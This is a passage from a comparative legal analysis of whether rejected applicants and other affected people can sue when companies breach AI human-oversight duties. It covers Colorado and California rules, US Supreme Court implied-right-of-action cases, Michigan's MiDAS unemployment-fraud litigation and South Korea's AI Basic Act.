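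If the company ignored her, she could not sue under this law. Colorado treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice. Its consumer law often allows private suits over such practices, but the legislature reserved enforcement of these rules for the attorney general. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. If each of the 400 rejections counted separately, the company could in theory owe $8 million, but none of that money would compensate the applicants.

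It is uncertain how often the attorney general will act. Draft rules of October 2026 came with a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind the attorney general. The Chamber wants at least a year to comply, or an enforceable policy with a chance to correct mistakes. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have asked for stronger rules.

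The objection about uncertainty is reasonable, but the promise to pursue only egregious or intentional violations is worse for the applicant. One recruiter's rushed review is neither, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

### California's way out

California's privacy agency finished its regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. They cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Businesses must give people notice before using the technology, explain on request how it affected them, and in many cases let them opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It also need not offer one for some hiring software that works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully.

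California's regulations apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To keep a system outside them, the human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires, but a Californian company that puts a competent recruiter in charge avoids the regulations, whereas a European company must put a competent person in charge because the system is high-risk.

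The difference affects what counts as a breach. A Californian company that uses an untrained recruiter becomes subject to the rules on notice, explanation and opting out, and breaks the law only if it ignores those rules. Colorado's approach is broader because it can cover software that materially influences a decision, even when a competent human makes that decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds vastly different and notes that California's privacy law exempts many organisations altogether.

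The California privacy act lets people sue over certain data breaches, but it bars private suits based on any of its other provisions, including suits brought under another law. The bar on suits under other laws matters most, because American lawyers have two well-tried ways to use a violation of one law to support a claim under another.

### Borrowing the breach

In many US states, a claimant can use a breach of statute to prove negligence. Under this rule, called negligence per se, the court applies the standard set by the statute instead of asking what a careful person would have done. The claimant must belong to the group the statute protects and have suffered the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. For example, if a state required hospitals to train the people who oversee triage software, and an untrained nurse missed a patient's stroke, the patient could argue that the hospital's breach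 was itself negligent. She would still have to prove that the breach caused her harm.

Some courts use a statute less strictly, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The federal health privacy law HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. But when a clinic sent Emily Byrne's medical file to a court without telling her, Connecticut's Supreme Court held in 2014 that HIPAA could help define the care the clinic owed her under state negligence law.

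A clause that rules out private suits "under this Act" does not necessarily stop a patient from suing for negligence, because that suit is not brought under the Act. Courts disagree about how far such clauses reach. A clause that also covers suits under any other law is much harder to get around, which is presumably why Colorado's 2024 Act and California's privacy law used one.

A negligence claim would rarely help the job applicant. American courts, like German and Irish ones, restrict compensation for purely financial loss, so she would first have to prove that she had a special relationship with the company.

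The other route is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and lets people sue over a breach of almost any other law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), customers accused a bank of breaching federal rules on disclosing account fees. Congress had repealed the private right to sue under those rules, but California's Supreme Court let the customers sue under the state law. People can therefore use the state law even when the original statute gives them no right to sue, unless a legislature has barred such claims.

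The privacy act contains such a bar. Even without it, the applicant would need to have lost money or property, and the court could only order the company to stop the practice or return what it had taken from her. The company has taken no money from her, so she could get at most an order to stop the practice.

### How American federal courts treat silence

No US federal statute contains a general duty like the one in Article 26(2). If Congress created one without mentioning private suits, the applicant would have to persuade a federal court that the statute implied a right to sue.

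Persuading a US court to infer a private right to sue from a statute would have been easier in the 1960s. In *J. I. Case Co. v. Borak* (1964), the US Supreme Court wrote that courts must provide whatever remedies are necessary to make Congress's purpose effective. This is close to the principle of effectiveness that the EU's Court of Justice relied on in *Muñoz*.

The approach became more structured in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cort v. Ash* (1975). Bethlehem Steel had paid for newspaper advertisements about the 1972 presidential campaign, and a man who owned 50 of its shares sued the directors. A criminal statute banned corporate spending on federal elections but did not let shareholders sue. The Court asked four things:

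- Does the statute create a right for a particular class of people that includes the claimant?
- Is there any sign that the legislature wanted to create or deny a private remedy?
- Would such a remedy fit the purposes of the law?
- Does the subject traditionally belong to state law?

The shareholder lost because the ban was mainly meant to protect elections from corporate money, and making directors repay Bethlehem would not undo any influence on the vote. Congress had meanwhile created a commission to receive complaints, so anyone who wanted to stop future spending had to complain to it first.

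Four years later, in *Cannon v. University of Chicago*, the Court allowed a 39-year-old woman to sue two medical schools for sex discrimination after they turned her down. The statute provided that "no person" shall suffer such discrimination in federally funded education, and the Court treated this wording, which focused on the people protected, as critical.

But the U.S. Supreme Court was already becoming stricter. In *Touche Ross v. Redington*, also from 1979, it refused to imply a private claim under one section of a securities law, partly because a neighbouring section granted one expressly. Congress presumably would have done the same in the first section if it had wanted to allow private claims there.

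The decisive change came in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Alabama's policy of offering its driving test only in English. Martha Sandoval argued that this breached a federal regulation against practices with discriminatory effects. People could already sue over intentional discrimination under the statute behind the regulation, but the regulation also covered unintentional discrimination. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only Congress can create a private right of action, so an agency's regulation cannot create one that Congress did not.

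The Court wrote that statutes that focus on "the person regulated rather than the individuals protected" do not imply that Congress wanted to give anyone rights. This sentence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Court's Ruling*, is the most important one for the oversight duty. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that Congress had passed the civil rights law in 1964, when lawmakers could expect courts to provide the remedies necessary to protect individual rights. His objection has force for old statutes, since Congress could not have known it would later need clearer words, but it wouldn't help with a new AI law.

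### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the remaining openings for individuals to sue, in *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025). South Carolina had excluded Planned Parenthood from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Federal law required states to ensure that "any individual eligible for medical assistance" could choose any qualified provider. A patient, Julie Edwards, sued under Section 1983, which lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights.

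She lost six to three, although the provision mentioned individuals like her. The majority required explicit rights-creating terms with an "unmistakable focus" on individuals. It contrasted the provision with a law on nursing homes that gives residents a "right to be free from" certain restraints. It also rejected the argument that only private suits could make the rule effective, reasoning that Congress should weigh the costs and benefits of such suits.

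*Medina* concerned conditions attached to federal money, for which the Court demands especially clear language. In June 2026, it took a similarly strict view of ordinary regulation. Saba, an investor, wanted to cancel fund resolutions that limited shareholders' voting rights. With some exceptions, the Investment Company Act bars courts from denying rescission (the cancellation of an unlawful contract) "at the instance of any party". Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That Section 47(b) of the Investment Company Act* (2026) explains that the majority in *FS Credit v. Saba* read this as an instruction to courts that already have a case before them, rather than as permission to bring one.

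The Act also empowered a federal agency to investigate and sue, and expressly allowed private suits over other breaches. The majority took both provisions as signs that Congress had not wanted to allow private suits over the breach in this case. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Investment Company Act Of 1940 Does Not Create* (2026), Justice Barrett wrote that for a claim to exist, "we would have to create it". In dissent, Justice Jackson cited two congressional committee reports that supported implied private claims, but the majority saw no need to consult them.

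Less than two weeks later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China identify and persecute them. They relied on a 1789 statute under which the Court had once left open the possibility of a few new claims over violations of international law. The majority ruled out new claims entirely. The statute is unusual and involves foreign policy, so the decision has little direct bearing on hiring software, but its reasoning about who may create a right to sue was general.

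### Article 26(2) before an American judge

If Congress copied Article 26(2) word for word, along with the AI Act's fines and complaints procedure, a judge applying *Sandoval* could probably rule that affected individuals have no private right to sue because the provision mentions only the deployer and its overseers. The judge would probably not need to consider the fines or the complaints procedure.

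The fines, the complaints procedure and, if Congress copied it too, the right to an explanation would weaken the applicant's case. After *FS Credit*, each suggests that Congress knew how to provide for enforcement and chose not to give her a claim. Proof that the authority had ignored hundreds of complaints might eventually help her in the EU, but an American court would tell her to ask Congress to change the law.

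The duty to notify affected people in Article 26(11) would be a closer case, though perhaps only slightly. It identifies who should receive the notice, but the Medicaid provision also identified its beneficiaries. Article 86 would be the strongest basis for a claim because it uses the word "right", but the court would still have to find that Congress meant the affected person to enforce that right herself.

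Even with an express right to sue, claimants in federal court must have suffered concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. Congress had given them a right to sue, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to third parties could recover damages. Under the same rule, an applicant who was hired despite careless oversight could not sue over it in federal court.

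State courts apply their own tests to state statutes, and some remain closer to *Cort*. Colorado's courts, for instance, ask whether the claimant belongs to the group the law benefits, whether the legislature implicitly intended a private claim, and whether such a claim would fit the law's purposes. If a state copied Article 26(2) without barring private claims, its courts might therefore reach a different answer than federal courts would.

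In practice, American applicants rely on discrimination law. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The timing suggests that nobody read the application, but Mobley has to prove discrimination, and showing that a recruiter neglected all applicants equally would not be enough.

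### Michigan's unemployment cases

People can sometimes recover money for missing human oversight even where no statute requires it. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that searched benefit records for discrepancies and treated many of them as fraud. The agency sent questions to online accounts that some people no longer checked. If they did not answer in time, the agency could find them guilty of fraud, demand the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seize tax refunds or wages.

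The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings issued up to August 2015. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the system made alone were wrong, as were about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. Staff involvement may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty. But with 44% of those findings wrong, staff involvement was a poor safeguard against false accusations.

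The agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refunds. It later accepted that he had committed no fraud. He and others sued, arguing that the agency had breached the due process clause of Michigan's constitution by taking their property without proper notice or a chance to defend themselves.

The litigation took seven years. In 2019, Michigan's Supreme Court held that the claimants had not sued too late, because the time limit ran from when the agency took their money, not from when it first sent a notice. In July 2022, the court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages directly under the constitution. Courts may award such damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to the legislature, or the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

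Bauserman's claim was that the state had taken his money unlawfully, without first giving him the fair procedure that due process required, so he did not have to show that the agency owed him a trained caseworker or that a better one would have spotted the mistake. This route is narrow because the constitution binds the state and not a private employer, and the rejected applicant had no property right in a job she never held. The person wrongly refused housing benefit could use a similar argument in Michigan, particularly if the office had stopped a benefit she was already receiving.

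Other states do not have to follow Michigan, and the federal courts offer more limited remedies. People can sue state and local officials under Section 1983 for violating the federal constitution, but they cannot recover damages from the state itself. The Supreme Court has become almost as reluctant to create damages claims against federal officials for constitutional violations as it is to read unstated ones into statutes.

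### South Korea's silence

South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies recruitment and loan screening as high-impact uses of AI. Businesses that provide such AI must manage its risks, protect users, keep records and have people manage and supervise it. The Act also entitles affected people to a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.

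The company in the hiring example might have none of these duties. The Act places them on businesses that develop AI or use it to offer products and services. An employer that licenses ranking software only to choose its own staff may count as a "user" of the vendor's product. If so, the vendor would have to organise supervision even though the recruiter works for the employer. This is almost the reverse of how the EU divides the tasks.

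Public enforcement is mild. The responsible minister can order a business to correct a breach, and a business that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

Korea's AI Basic Act neither grants nor excludes a private claim, so an affected person would turn to Article 750 of the Civil Act, which makes anyone who unlawfully causes loss, intentionally or negligently, liable for it. That clause is broad enough to cover financial loss, and a court could treat a breach of the supervision duty as evidence that the business acted unlawfully. When people sue the state over an official's breach of duty, Korean courts ask whether the duty exists at least partly to protect individuals. If they asked the same about the supervision duty, the claimant could point to the AI Basic Act's definition of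 affected persons, which covers people whose life, safety or fundamental rights AI significantly affects.

South Korean data protection law gives an affected person stronger rights if no human took part in the decision. Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. They can claim compensation for a breach, and the organisation must then prove that it was not at fault.

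### What courts do with a silent statute

When a statute doesn't say whether individuals can sue over a breach, the answer depends on how judges treat that silence. A requirement to assign competent overseers could support a claim in France, where breaching a statutory duty generally counts as fault, but the same wording would almost certainly fail to support one in an American federal court. The results could differ even if neither legislature had given private suits much thought.

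Even within the United States, courts draw opposite conclusions when a statute doesn't say whether individuals can sue, and neither approach is more faithful to the text. In *FS Credit*, the federal Supreme Court required a sign that Congress wanted private suits, while in *Rose*, California's Supreme Court required a sign that the legislature wanted to prevent them.

This gives the applicant in the EU a modest argument. Colorado and California show that legislators can include a clause to keep AI rules out of private litigation when they want to. The AI Act contains no comparable clause, and Article 85 preserves other remedies. A national court that allows a claim under its ordinary law of fault is therefore not defying the EU legislature. But the applicant still needs a basis for the claim in national law, so the argument is much more useful in France than in Ireland.

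The laws that allow private suits also give the company some arguments. The United Kingdom and Quebec tie those suits to a person's rights over their own data and the decision made about them, such as the right to have someone review that decision. Neither lets a job applicant enforce a general standard for recruiters' training. Brazil's bill comes nearest, because it would put human supervision and access to the courts in the same statute, but a judge would still have to connect the two.
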